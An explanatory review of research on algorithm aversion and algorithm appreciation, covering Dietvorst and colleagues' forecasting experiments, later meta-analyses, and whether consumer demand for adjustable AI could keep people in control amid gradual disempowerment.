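# Algorithm aversion and the demand for AI that people can adjust

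## What is algorithm aversion, and why might it keep humans in charge of AI?

Algorithm aversion is the tendency of people to choose a human judge over an algorithm that they know, or have just seen, to perform better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion*, a 2015 report of five experiments. In the first experiment, a volunteer plays an admissions officer at a business school. She reads eight facts about each of 15 past applicants, such as their undergraduate degree, admission test score and interview quality, and predicts the student's percentile in the class on a combined measure of success. After each prediction, she sees her own number, a statistical model's prediction and the true result. The model is off by about 23 percentiles on average, while people in her position are off by about 27. She is then offered a dollar for every forecast within five percentiles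 of the true result for ten more applicants. Before starting, she must choose whether to be paid according to her own forecasts or the model's for all ten, and she chooses her own.

She had good evidence against that choice. Across the five experiments, 83 per cent of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet people who saw both were still among the least likely to bet on it. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who excuses her own bad guess about the traffic but stops trusting her GPS after it makes the same mistake.

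They use "algorithm" to mean any evidence-based formula or rule for forecasting. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) uses the word more widely, for a procedure that takes in data, computes, and returns a prediction, summary or recommendation, and includes machine learning. The wider sense suits a question about commercial AI, so "algorithm" here means any fixed procedure that turns data into a forecast, recommendation or decision, from a sum of three weighted numbers to a large language model.

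### Why anyone expected people to use algorithms

The expectation rests on decades of research comparing experts with formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies of forecasts, including forecasts of academic performance and parole violations, and found that formulas outperformed experts. Robyn Dawes later gathered evidence that simple linear models, which weight a few facts and add them up, beat experts at clinical diagnosis and at predicting the success of graduate students. By 2000 Grove and colleagues had pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Dietvorst and colleagues report that algorithms in these studies outperformed human forecasters by 10 per cent on average, and did better far more often than they did worse. Some of the advantage comes from avoiding human error. Sunstein and Gaffe say algorithms can reduce or remove bias, random variation in judgement,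 miscalculation and poor recall, among other failings.

Practitioners were slow to adopt the formulas. A 2009 survey of 183 clinical psychologists found that only 31 per cent used algorithms for clinical predictions. An earlier survey of 240 firms found that many forecast without algorithms, and that those using them made fewer errors. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), the sequel to the first set of experiments, cites both surveys.

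Studies do not always find that formulas are better than human judgement. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) covers rules that help doctors decide whether a patient has a disease. It concludes, from a limited number of studies, that these rules are rarely superior to clinical judgement. Methods that classified more patients as free of the disease generally also missed more diagnoses. A doctor who sets aside such a rule may not be making a mistake.

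For this reason, it matters which definition of aversion a writer uses. In the strict sense, aversion means refusing an algorithm even though it performs better than a human, which looks like an error. Sunstein and Gaffe point out that researchers also apply the term when nobody knows which performs better, and even when the human does. The 2015 experiments concern what happens after people see an algorithm err, but Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) complain in a footnote to *Algorithm appreciation* that other authors have cited those experiments as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general. Their title refers to the opposite tendency, in which people give advice more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings can both be true. In the 2015 experiments, too, most people who had no information about the model's performance were content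 to use it.

The 2016 sequel compared locked and adjustable algorithms. A locked algorithm is one whose output the user must accept unchanged or not use at all. An adjustable algorithm lets the user change the output before it is final, either freely or within a set limit, such as 10 percentiles up or down. Uptake, the share of people who choose to use an algorithm when they could do without it, rose considerably when people could adjust the model's forecasts, even slightly. The researchers thought the result would interest any organisation that wants its customers to use algorithms. This commercial interest connects the experiments to the larger worry about whether humans will stay in charge of AI.

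### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that gave them that influence. This could happen without a sudden takeover or hostile AI. They argue that large social systems serve human interests tolerably well partly because people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems depend on people. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so both have had reason to keep people educated, solvent and reasonably content. If AI can do the work, that reason weakens. People also lose some of their direct influence, because those who earn less have less to spend. Losses in one system then spread to the others, as when companies that have grown rich on AI use their money to shape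 law and opinion. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues think the eventual loss of influence could be irreversible, and they say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent it.

Other writers dispute the scenario. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the mechanisms in two such accounts, one by Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that both assume technical progress in AI continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence.

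Consumer choice is one of the explicit channels, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of US output, so a widespread taste for AI that leaves decisions to its user could have considerable influence. Kulveit and colleagues include cultural norms in favour of human agency among their possible remedies, but they expect attempts to limit AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, since the more value a restriction gives up, the greater the incentive to get round it. A preference that customers pay for avoids some of that difficulty, because companies would profit from keeping people in charge. But the preference has this effect only while people have incomes to spend, and Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose out to competitors.

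### The market argument

Set out in full, the hopeful case has five steps.

1. People dislike algorithms whose output they cannot influence.
2. They therefore choose adjustable algorithms over locked ones, or pay more for them.
3. Sellers respond by supplying AI that its users can adjust.
4. The control that sellers supply is real, in the sense that what the user does changes what happens.
5. The preference lasts as AI improves.

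If all five steps hold, companies have a lasting commercial reason to sell AI that leaves people in charge. But any one step can fail even if the other four hold, so the argument is weaker than it looks. If each step were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three.

The volunteer who stopped using the admissions model had seen it make errors, and she may have objected to those errors rather than disliked algorithms in general. If so, a more accurate model would satisfy her, whether or not she could adjust it.

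People may also sincerely hold a preference but not act on it when they buy. *Creative destruction* (2026) reports an experimental market in which people designed games and then, as consumers, stated what they would pay for games by human designers and by an AI. Telling some of them how much humans had been involved in production did not change demand, and the consumers still preferred the AI's games. They had just designed games themselves and knew the effort involved, which should have made them value human work more. The experiment tested preferences about who made a product, not about controlling it in use, but it still suggests caution in predicting sales from how people feel about human involvement.

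Sellers may find that giving users control costs more than it brings in, or that buyers accept a rival's product that they can't adjust because it works so much better.

The requirement that control be real is perhaps the easiest to overlook, because buyers can feel in control without having any. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, participants said that deciding to buy and use the robot increased their sense of agency, even if the robot then acted autonomously or a third party operated it. A company could therefore give buyers that feeling just by selling them the robot. Uptake would rise and the company would profit, but people would have no more influence over what the robot did.

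If people want to adjust an algorithm because they expect it to err, they should want this less as it makes fewer errors. The market would then protect human control while AI is unreliable and stop protecting it once AI becomes reliable, which is when people worried about gradual disempowerment would most want that protection.

### Distrust, the wish to decide, and the willingness to pay

How long the preference lasts depends heavily on the reason for it. Someone who refuses to let an algorithm decide may distrust it, or may trust it but want to make the choice herself, whatever the outcome. A good enough track record can overcome the distrust but not the wish to decide. Neither attitude gives a company a reason to act until people are willing to pay more or accept worse results to keep an algorithm from deciding.

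Sunstein and Gaffe list the desire for agency and control separately from lack of understanding and trust as causes of algorithm aversion. They illustrate the first with people who navigate without an app, plan their own holidays or pick their own stocks, and the second with social media algorithms. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), about 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, and they gave both kinds of reason. Some wanted it to "leave the decision to the human", while others feared bias, though they disagreed about its direction. An unbiased AI would satisfy only those whose objection was bias.

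Experimenters can try to isolate the wish for control by holding performance constant. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 people played a cooperative game with AI partners. Players could set the behaviour of some partners, while others had fixed behaviour or settings that the player could not see. All else equal, players strongly preferred the controllable partner to the one with hidden settings. However, they also rated it as more effective and more predictable, as a partner is easier to predict when you have chosen its settings. The result therefore does not fully separate the wish for control from trust.

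Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, measured several of these attitudes together. They asked 289 US adults about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, in 45 situations from travel booking to emotional support. Other things equal, each extra point of trust in the agent was linked to nearly half a point more desired automation on a five-point scale. How much human collaboration people thought a task required had no such link to desired automation, so a person could want the AI to do most of the work and still want to be part of it.

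Trust and the desire for automation predicted whether respondents would pay anything for the service, but not how much those willing to pay would spend. The amounts are what respondents said they would pay for an AI service as a whole. The market argument depends on how much more people would pay for the right to decide, which the survey did not ask.

### Adjusting, approving, overriding and setting goals

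Control over an AI system can also mean adjusting its output or overriding it. Adjusting means changing the algorithm's answer somewhat, so that the algorithm still largely determines the result. In the 2016 experiments, for example, some participants could shift a forecast by up to 10 percentiles. Overriding means replacing the algorithm's answer with one's own. Another condition in the same experiments let participants do this for 10 of 20 forecasts, with no limit on the size of the change, and the model alone determined the other 10.

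Now that AI agents take actions, approval has become the more natural form of control, because a user can't slightly adjust a hotel booking as she can a number. The agent prepares everything and waits for her consent. One respondent to Wheeler and colleagues wanted an agent to arrange appointments but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Of 2,156 written answers, 66 per cent described AI that assists or collaborates and 48 per cent described AI that carries out the task by itself. A quarter described both at once, which Wheeler and colleagues call bounded autonomy. Approval lets the user veto the final step but gives her much less say over which options reach her, and even the veto may give her little control if she taps "yes" forty times a day.

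When setting goals, the user decides before the work starts what the system should aim for and what it must leave alone, and the system decides the rest. The players who set their partner's behaviour in the cooperative game had this kind of control. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) extends the idea to limits on an agent's conduct: whether it may run in the background, which data it may collect for a task, what it may keep afterwards, and which decisions it may make without asking. The last limit determines how often the user must approve a decision. More controls also make a system harder to use, as the paper acknowledges, so users given every control may leave most of them at their default settings.

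## Do people abandon algorithms after seeing them err?

Dietvorst and colleagues designed five studies to test whether watching an algorithm make mistakes causes algorithm aversion. Earlier writers had proposed many other causes, including that people find algorithms dehumanising, want perfect forecasts, or doubt that a formula can take account of an unusual applicant. Most of these proposals rested on anecdote. The 2015 studies varied what participants saw before they chose between a statistical model and a human forecaster. If seeing errors puts people off, participants who have watched the model should choose it less often than those who haven't, even when they have seen it forecast better than the human.

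### Two tasks and four groups

Studies 1, 2 and 4 used the business school task, in which participants predicted how well past applicants did. In Studies 3a and 3b, participants instead saw five facts about a US state, such as its population rank and its number of major airports, and guessed its rank, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers in 2011. The researchers built the model for this task from the same kinds of facts and from passenger data for 2006 to 2010.

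In every study except Study 2, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group saw no forecasts before choosing. A second made practice forecasts and learned the true results, so they saw only their own errors. A third saw the model's practice forecasts and the true results but made no forecasts. The fourth saw both their own forecasts and the model's. Practice lasted 15 rounds in the business school task and 10 in the airline task.

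Everyone then chose whose forecasts would determine their bonus. In the business school task, the choice applied to all ten paid forecasts. In the airline task, it applied to a single forecast, which paid a dollar if exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error, down to nothing at seven ranks. Participants could not combine the two sources or adjust the model's forecasts.

| Study | Task | Participants | Model's rival | Model's average error in practice | Human's average error in practice |
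|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Business school | 361 | The participant | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles |
| 2 | Business school | 206 | The participant | 22.6 percentiles | 29.1 percentiles |
| 3a | Airline passengers | 410 | The participant | 4.3 ranks | 8.5 ranks |
| 3b | Airline passengers | 1,036 | The participant | 4.4 ranks | 8.3 ranks |
| 4 | Business school | 354 | Another person | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles |

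The human forecasters made 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model in the business school task and 90 to 97 per cent more in the airline task. The business school model was not especially good, but the human forecasts there were barely related to students' actual results, with a correlation of 0.16 against 0.53 for the model's. In the airline task, the correlations were 0.69 for the humans and 0.92 for the model. Participants in every group of every study would have earned more on average by choosing the model.

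### What participants chose

Study 3b gives the clearest picture because it is the largest. *Reproducing the original findings*, an online guide to replicating experiments, reproduces the study's published results from the original data. The table below combines the guide's counts with the beliefs that Dietvorst and colleagues recorded.

| What participants had seen | Participants | Chose the model | Confidence in the model (1 to 5) | Confidence in themselves (1 to 5) | States they expected the model to rank exactly (of 50) | States they expected to rank exactly themselves (of 50) |
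|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 267 | 54% | 3.75 | 2.92 | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Own forecasts only | 261 | 60% | 3.61 | 2.78 | 25.2 | 8.4 |
| Model's forecasts only | 253 | 44% | 3.34 | 2.83 | 15.2 | 9.1 |
| Both | 255 | 42% | 3.36 | 2.90 | 15.8 | 8.6 |

Among participants who had not seen the model make forecasts, 57 per cent bet on it, compared with 43 per cent of those who had. Seeing their own errors made no detectable difference to participants' choices. The model was the choice of 51 per cent of those who had practised forecasting and 49 per cent of those who had not.

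"Abandon" is therefore a strong word here. Watching the model changed the choice of about one participant in seven. More than two in five still chose the model after seeing its errors, and nearly half of those who had not seen it perform chose their own forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that algorithm aversion must have other important causes. The effect was about as large in Study 3a as in Study 3b. It was larger in Study 1, even though the model's advantage over people was much smaller in that study.

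Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 saw the model do better, but the proportion varied by task. The group sizes in the researchers' footnotes imply that it was about two-thirds in Studies 1 and 4 and at least nine in ten in the airline studies. About a third of the people in Study 1 who saw both had therefore done at least as well as the model, so they had some reason to choose their own forecasts.

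Leaving those people out weakens the result but doesn't eliminate it. In Studies 1, 3b and 4, participants who had seen the model outperform the human were still significantly less likely to choose it than participants who had never seen it forecast. In Study 3a the difference was in the same direction but was not significant (p = 0.11).

The payment rule could also have produced the aversion, so Study 2 tested three rules on people who all saw both sets of forecasts. Some earned money for forecasts within 5 percentiles of the truth, some for forecasts within 20, and some according to their average error. The aversion appeared under all three rules. The model was least popular under the 20-percentile rule. Participants under that rule had more confidence in their own forecasts (3.2 out of 5, against 2.7 under the other rules) but about the same confidence in the model's, apparently because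 they thought they could hit the easier target themselves.

The researchers report in a footnote that some similar studies run before Study 3a had given weaker results, so they repeated Study 3a on a larger sample, as Study 3b, to make sure its result was not due to chance. The Study 3b result is unlikely to be due to chance, since a difference that large would arise by luck about three times in a million. But the earlier results are a reason not to treat 14 percentage points as the typical effect of seeing an algorithm err.

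### Confidence in the model and in oneself

Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the choices to people losing confidence in a model more readily than in a human after seeing mistakes. In all four studies with the four groups, watching the model lowered confidence in it, while watching the human lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4. In Study 1, average confidence in the model was 3.0 among participants who had seen nothing and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.7 among those who had seen nothing and just under 2.5 among those who had seen only themselves. That difference was too small to distinguish from chance, although participants' errors were larger than the model's.

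Lower confidence in the model statistically explained part of the effect in each of the four studies, while changes in confidence in the human did not. Among people who rated the model below the human, those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Most people who rated the two equally chose the human, so the model had to seem better before a majority would use it.

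People may hold the double standard partly because they expect human forecasters to learn. Participants in Studies 2 to 4 rated the human as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, though they rated the model as better at weighing information consistently. Cade Massey, one of the three researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that people see a model as relatively fixed and overestimate how much a person will improve. In Study 2, participants' average error fell only slightly, from 29.1 percentiles during 15 practice rounds with feedback to 28.6 in the ten paid rounds that followed.

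### When the rival is another person

A participant may bet on herself because she enjoys using her own forecasts or dislikes handing over a decision. Study 4 removes both motives. The researchers paired each participant with someone from Study 1 and showed her exactly what that person had seen, including any forecasts that person had made. She then chose whether to bet on the model's forecasts or that person's.

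Participants who had watched the model perform were again less likely to choose it. Choosing a stranger's forecasts over the model's gave them no more control, so at least part of the aversion is an objection to the algorithm's errors rather than a wish for control.

Study 4 also suggests that people judge themselves more gently than they judge others. Seeing a stranger's mistakes lowered confidence in the stranger from 3.1 to 2.8, whereas participants in the other studies kept most of their confidence in themselves. People also seemed more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that this comparison is between separate experiments, but they suggest that aversion may be stronger among people who could be replaced by the algorithm.

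### Did participants simply learn that the model was worse than they thought?

Participants who think less of a model after watching it may be learning rather than showing bias. Before they see it perform, they have to guess how good it is. If they guess too high, watching it should lower their opinion.

Participants' beliefs in Study 3b partly support this reading. Those who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. Those who had watched the model expected about 15, which was still far too many but closer. In Study 1, people who had seen no predictions thought the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47 per cent of the time, and those who had watched only the model said 28 per cent. Judging from the bonuses, the true figure was about 18 per cent.

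But they had overestimated themselves as well. Participants who had seen nothing expected to rank 17 states exactly, while people actually managed about 2. After practice, their estimate fell to between 8 and 9. Experience halved what people expected of both the model and themselves, so they still expected the model to do nearly twice as well and had no reason to switch from the model to their own judgment. The asymmetry that Dietvorst and colleagues found in confidence ratings is hard to see in these more concrete estimates.

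Estimates of average error fit the charitable reading even less well. In Study 3b, participants who had seen no results guessed that the model would be off by 5.1 ranks on average; the true figure was about 4.4. Those who had seen both the model's results and their own guessed 6.5, so watching the model made their estimates worse, though the smaller Study 3a does not show this pattern. The same people estimated their own average error at 8.3 ranks, which was almost exactly right. On average, then, they believed that the model was more accurate than they were, but 58 per cent of them bet on themselves.

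Average beliefs can hide individuals who believed they were better than the model, and those individuals may have made many of the bets. The researchers tested a version of this by looking only at participants in Study 3b who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect. Among them, 63 per cent of those who had not watched the model forecast chose it, compared with 55 per cent of those who had. This 8-point gap is smaller than the 14-point gap in the whole sample, which suggests that changed beliefs account for some of the effect. The test is imprecise because the experiment changed who held the belief. Still, learning seems to be a better explanation for people's lower opinion of the model than for their preference for a forecaster they expected to do worse.

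### The appeal of a near-perfect answer

In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) offer an explanation that does not require any special dislike of algorithms. They propose that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each further unit of error bothers them less than the one before. Being off by 2 instead of exactly right therefore feels much worse than being off by 12 instead of 10. Someone who feels this way will take risks to be exactly right, and human judgement is usually the riskier option.

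A small example shows how this can reverse a choice. Suppose a model is always off by 4 units, while a human forecaster is exactly right half the time and off by 9 units the other half, so her average error is 4.5. Anyone who wants the lowest average error should choose the model. But suppose the displeasure an error causes is the square root of its size. The model then causes a displeasure of 2 every time. The human causes none half the time and 3 the other half, an average of 1.5, so she is the better choice. The model would have to be off by only 2.25 units each time, half the human's average error, to cause as little displeasure as she does.

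In nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti found that people chose between forecasting methods by how likely each seemed to produce a near-perfect answer. Other things equal, people preferred the method whose performance varied more. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes one experiment in which participants would pay more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of perfection than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings.

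The theory also predicts that aversion will be worst in unpredictable fields, where even the best possible algorithm rarely gets the answer exactly right and so has less to offer someone who cares mainly about exact answers. Dietvorst and Bharti gave participants tasks with different amounts of unavoidable uncertainty and an algorithm that always followed the best strategy. As uncertainty rose, more people chose their own predictions, including people who recognised that the algorithm was better on average. If this holds outside the laboratory, resistance should last longest in fields such as investing and medicine, where no improvement in AI can remove all the uncertainty.

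Later work supports the basic claim about how errors feel. In *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, Dietvorst (2025) asked people how happy they would be with predictions of how many of a flower's five petals would have spots. Their ratings fell by 2.3 points on a nine-point scale when a prediction went from exactly right to one petal out, and by less than one point for each further petal of error. In another study, participants saw past results that averaged 3.2 spotted petals, with 5 the most common result, and chose between three models' predictions for the next flower. Sixty-one per cent chose the model predicting 5, and only 13 per cent chose the one predicting the average. Mathematical confusion probably doesn't explain such preferences, because in two related studies people with better number skills were more likely to predict the most common result.

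Designers usually build statistical models to avoid large errors. Dietvorst found that people prefer models built with diminishing sensitivity to error, which are designed to be right as often as possible, with less weight on the size of the errors they do make. A seller could therefore make an algorithm more popular by changing which errors it makes, without offering users any control.

Diminishing sensitivity doesn't fit the 2015 results neatly. In the example above, the human gets more answers exactly right than the model does, but in Study 3b the model ranked 12 per cent of states exactly and people ranked 4 per cent. Participants in every group also thought the model more likely to be perfect, so anyone who cared only about perfect answers should have chosen it. Seeing the model perform did narrow its perceived lead. On a nine-point scale of how likely each was to make a perfect prediction,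 the model led by 1.8 points among people who had seen neither perform and by about 1 point among those who had seen both. That could explain a shift towards the human, but not why a majority chose the human.

Another of Dietvorst's findings may fill the gap. He told Chicago Booth that people treat human judgement as their default and ask whether an algorithm meets some performance target, when they should ask whether it beats the human. In one study, participants who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their goal kept to human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. On this account, people who see a model err learn that it misses their target, but they never hold the human to the same target. A sufficiently accurate algorithm would meet it. Dietvorst and colleagues likewise presume that people would keep using a model despite its errors if it outperformed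 humans by enough, but their studies did not find how much that is. They did not consider the question urgent because algorithms rarely beat people by more than theirs did, but it matters more for predicting how people will treat much more capable AI.

### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

Despite the result's influence, *Replication report resources*, from the same online guide as the reanalysis, lists only one published direct replication, Jung and Seiter's 2021 repeat of Study 3b. It reports that the effect in that replication was similar in size to the original, which was about 14 points. The guide also outlines a new replication with 250 Australians in each of the four groups, which would have a 99 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

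Newer studies are relevant to this result but don't test it directly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the US general public with a sample from the military academy at West Point, and counts any failure to follow correct algorithmic advice as algorithm aversion. The rates were almost identical, at 45.1 and 44.4 per cent. But this measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer, a limitation noted in the paper. The study also doesn't compare people who have seen the algorithm err with people who haven't.

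*Factors affecting preferences* (2025) reports experiments on how feedback affects the choice between human and algorithmic forecasts. In one experiment, guidance showing how accurate each kind of forecast was could eliminate the effects of feedback. In the 2015 studies, participants who saw both forecasters had to work out which was more accurate from 10 or 15 rounds, and the model was visibly wrong in nearly every one. If a plain statement of accuracy is enough to remove the effects of seeing those errors, a company with a good record can remedy this kind of aversion cheaply by publishing that record.

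## How widespread is the aversion?

The 2015 experiments examined how people respond after watching a model make mistakes. Often people can't observe those mistakes. A climate forecast may take decades to prove right or wrong, and a manager who hires by algorithm never learns how the rejected candidates would have done. Logg and colleagues studied people in this position, who knew only that a piece of advice came from an algorithm, and found that these people gave it more weight than the same advice from other people.

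### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues measured weight on advice, which is how far someone moves from her first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between them:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds. After reading that an algorithm estimated 163, she changes her answer to 152. She has moved 9 of a possible 20 pounds toward the algorithm's estimate, so her weight on advice is 0.45. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it.

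In the first experiment, all 202 participants received the same advice of 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 earlier participants and a pound below the correct answer. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, which was true because averaging is a simple algorithm, and others read that it came from other people. On average, the first group moved 45% of the way from their initial guess to the advice, and the second group moved 30%. The gap was similar when people forecast the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and when they predicted whether one stranger would be attracted to another (38% against 26%). When 52 participants could choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant, 39 chose the algorithm.

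These results would have surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues showed the materials from the attraction experiment to 119 academic researchers, recruited largely through a professional society for the study of judgement, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. The academics expected people to give the human advice more weight, by 0.14 on average.

This appreciation is relative, however. In a further experiment, some participants received the guess of one person drawn at random from 314, while others received an algorithm's estimate based on all 314. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have given the single person's guess a weight of 0.5 and the algorithm's estimate a weight of 1. They gave them weights of 0.24 and 0.34. Researchers could call this appreciation because people relied more on the algorithm than on the person, or aversion because they relied on it much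 less than they should have. Some of the disagreement in this field comes from that choice of benchmark.

### When the rival is one's own judgement

In the 2015 experiments, most participants chose between the model and themselves. Logg and colleagues tested how much this mattered by reusing the airline-passenger task with 403 participants, none of whom saw any past forecasts. Among those who chose between the model and another participant, 88 per cent bet on the model, compared with 66 per cent of those who chose between the model and themselves.

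Confidence in the model was almost the same in both groups (3.8 and 3.7 out of 5), but participants were more confident in themselves (2.9) than in a stranger (2.5). The lower uptake therefore seems to come from people's regard for their own judgement. Two-thirds still chose the algorithm, compared with 54 per cent in the equivalent group of the largest 2015 study, so baseline uptake varies between samples.

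Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals, who forecast for a living, with 301 members of the public. Both groups estimated the weight of a man in a photograph and the probability of three events, including Britain formally beginning to leave the European Union by July 2017. The public gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice, but the professionals gave little weight to either.

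The researchers scored accuracy on the three events with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.08 if it occurs. The public and the professionals were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the public did better when it came from an algorithm, which the professionals had mostly ignored.

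Three events provide little evidence about accuracy, and the advice on one of them was poor. It gave a 12 per cent chance of sanctions over a cyber attack, and the sanctions were imposed two days before the deadline. The professionals also discounted human advice, so their behaviour looks more like resistance to advice in general than a particular dislike of algorithms.

### Experts, dates and diagnoses

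The human advisers in these experiments were ordinary participants, but in much of the research that finds aversion, the human is a doctor, fund manager or other expert. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found mild aversion on average, with a Cohen's d of −0.21, where zero means no preference. At −0.21, about 58 per cent of people responding to a human are more favourable than the average person responding to AI.

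*Descriptive Statistics*, the online record of their analysis, separates the results by whether the human was an expert. The average was −0.27 against experts and 0.01 against non-experts. People who prefer a doctor to a program, but have no preference between the program and a non-expert, may be choosing expertise. This could explain much of the conflict without any special attitude to algorithms.

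The task also seems to matter. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019) found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. *Let the Machine Decide*, a summary of that work for marketers, describes an experiment with online advertisements. For financial advice, 1.8 per cent of viewers clicked on an advertisement offering a human adviser and 1.6 per cent on one offering an algorithm. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1 and 0.5 per cent.

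People's sense of what is subjective can change. Castelo and colleagues asked participants to use an algorithm's prediction of a stock index, and described share prices either as following numerical indicators or as driven by feelings. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 under the first description and 0.22 under the second. Among other participants, who first read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions, the gap shrank to 0.04. A seller could therefore reduce this reluctance by changing how it describes the task or the product.

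The dating result seems to conflict with the attraction experiment, in which people gave the algorithm's advice more weight. This may be because the attraction experiment asked about two strangers, so a wrong answer didn't affect the participant's own life, while the advertisements offered advice about the viewer's own love life. If so, whether the outcome is personal to the user matters more than whether the subject is emotional.

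Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite evidence of aversion in medicine, which is both personal and serious. Work by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) shows that people prefer not to use algorithms for medical decisions, and in a 2013 study people preferred doctors who did not consult an algorithm. Dietvorst and Bartels contrast this reluctance with the more than one billion people who navigate with Google Maps and the millions of Americans who look for partners on dating sites that use algorithms. The use of these dating sites is a reason to interpret the advertisement experiment cautiously, since people may avoid an algorithm that advises them on love but still use one that finds them possible partners.

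### Does it matter whether the choice is real?

Many experiments ask people only to imagine a choice, so they lose nothing by choosing badly. In *Descriptive Statistics*, only 12 per cent of the results come from studies in which participants' choices affected their payment. Those studies show slightly less aversion (−0.16, against −0.22 in the others), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Hypothetical questions therefore do not fully account for the aversion, although the small number of such studies makes this conclusion less certain.

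A laboratory experiment on delegated investing at the University of Mannheim used real payments and found no aversion. In each session, the participant with the best score on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy became the fund manager. The others chose ten times whether that manager or an algorithm would make six investments for them. Each investment was either a bond that paid €3 or a stock that paid €5 or €1. The stock was either good or bad, and investors could infer which only from its results. The algorithm followed the best available statistical rule but still made visible mistakes, because even an investor who knew the stock's type would have picked the option that paid less 30 per cent of the time.

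When fees were equal, 56 per cent of investors first chose the algorithm over a human fund manager. The share fell to 44 per cent by the fourth and fifth choices, then rose to 63 per cent in the last two. Investors responded about equally to each euro of past performance, whether the algorithm or the manager had earned it, which suggests that the early fall was not a special reaction to the algorithm's errors. When one cost a euro or two more than the other, over 80 per cent chose the cheaper option.

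The design differs from the 2015 experiments in two ways that could explain the result. Investors could not invest for themselves, so they had no judgement of their own to defend. They had also watched each manager make about fifty decisions by the final choices, while participants in 2015 saw 10 or 15 forecasts. The algorithm's advantage averaged only €0.58 per choice, and investors took a while to respond to it. Because the experiment had only 114 students, and the human managers performed nearly as well as the algorithm, it cannot rule out a modest aversion, but it is evidence against a strong one.

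Higher stakes may still make people wary of algorithms. *Casting out the devil with beelzebub* (2024) reports a laboratory test of whether the fear of losing money would make people more willing to use an algorithm that was demonstrably better than a human expert. Participants became less willing to use it when they could lose money.

### Capability and personalisation

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, tries to explain the conflicting results. It proposes that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and don't think the task requires attention to the particular person. Across 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, people preferred AI where both conditions held (d = 0.27) and preferred humans elsewhere (d = −0.50).

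As MIT Sloan explains, coders rated each situation for AI's perceived capability and for the need for personalisation. Forecasting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting are two tasks for which people tend to prefer AI. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives the averages for all four combinations after removing eight outliers:

| | Personalisation seen as unnecessary | Personalisation seen as necessary |
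|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable than humans | 0.27 (106 results) | −0.43 (27 results) |
| AI not seen as more capable | −0.47 (92 results) | −0.36 (181 results) |

People can prefer a human in the lower row without disliking algorithms, since they think the machine is worse at the task. If AI improves and people notice, tasks should move from the lower row to the upper one. The upper right cell is more interesting for the market argument, because people there think AI is more capable and still prefer a human. It also has the least evidence, nearly all of it from before AI systems could draw on long conversations with a user. With such systems, people may come to think that AI can personalise too.

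The table also shows that an overall average is hard to interpret, because it depends on which tasks researchers chose to study. Only about a quarter of these results come from the kind of task in which people prefer AI. If researchers had studied more sales forecasts and fewer medical consultations, the average would have been more favourable to AI even though people's attitudes were the same.

The framework has weaknesses. The coders who judged how capable AI seems probably shared many of the participants' attitudes, so their ratings may partly reflect the preference they are supposed to explain. Even in the favourable cell, results vary so much that a new study could plausibly find mild aversion. The framework still did better than two obvious alternatives. The researchers also rated how analytical and how emotional each task was, but combinations using those ratings did not reliably predict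 when people would prefer AI.

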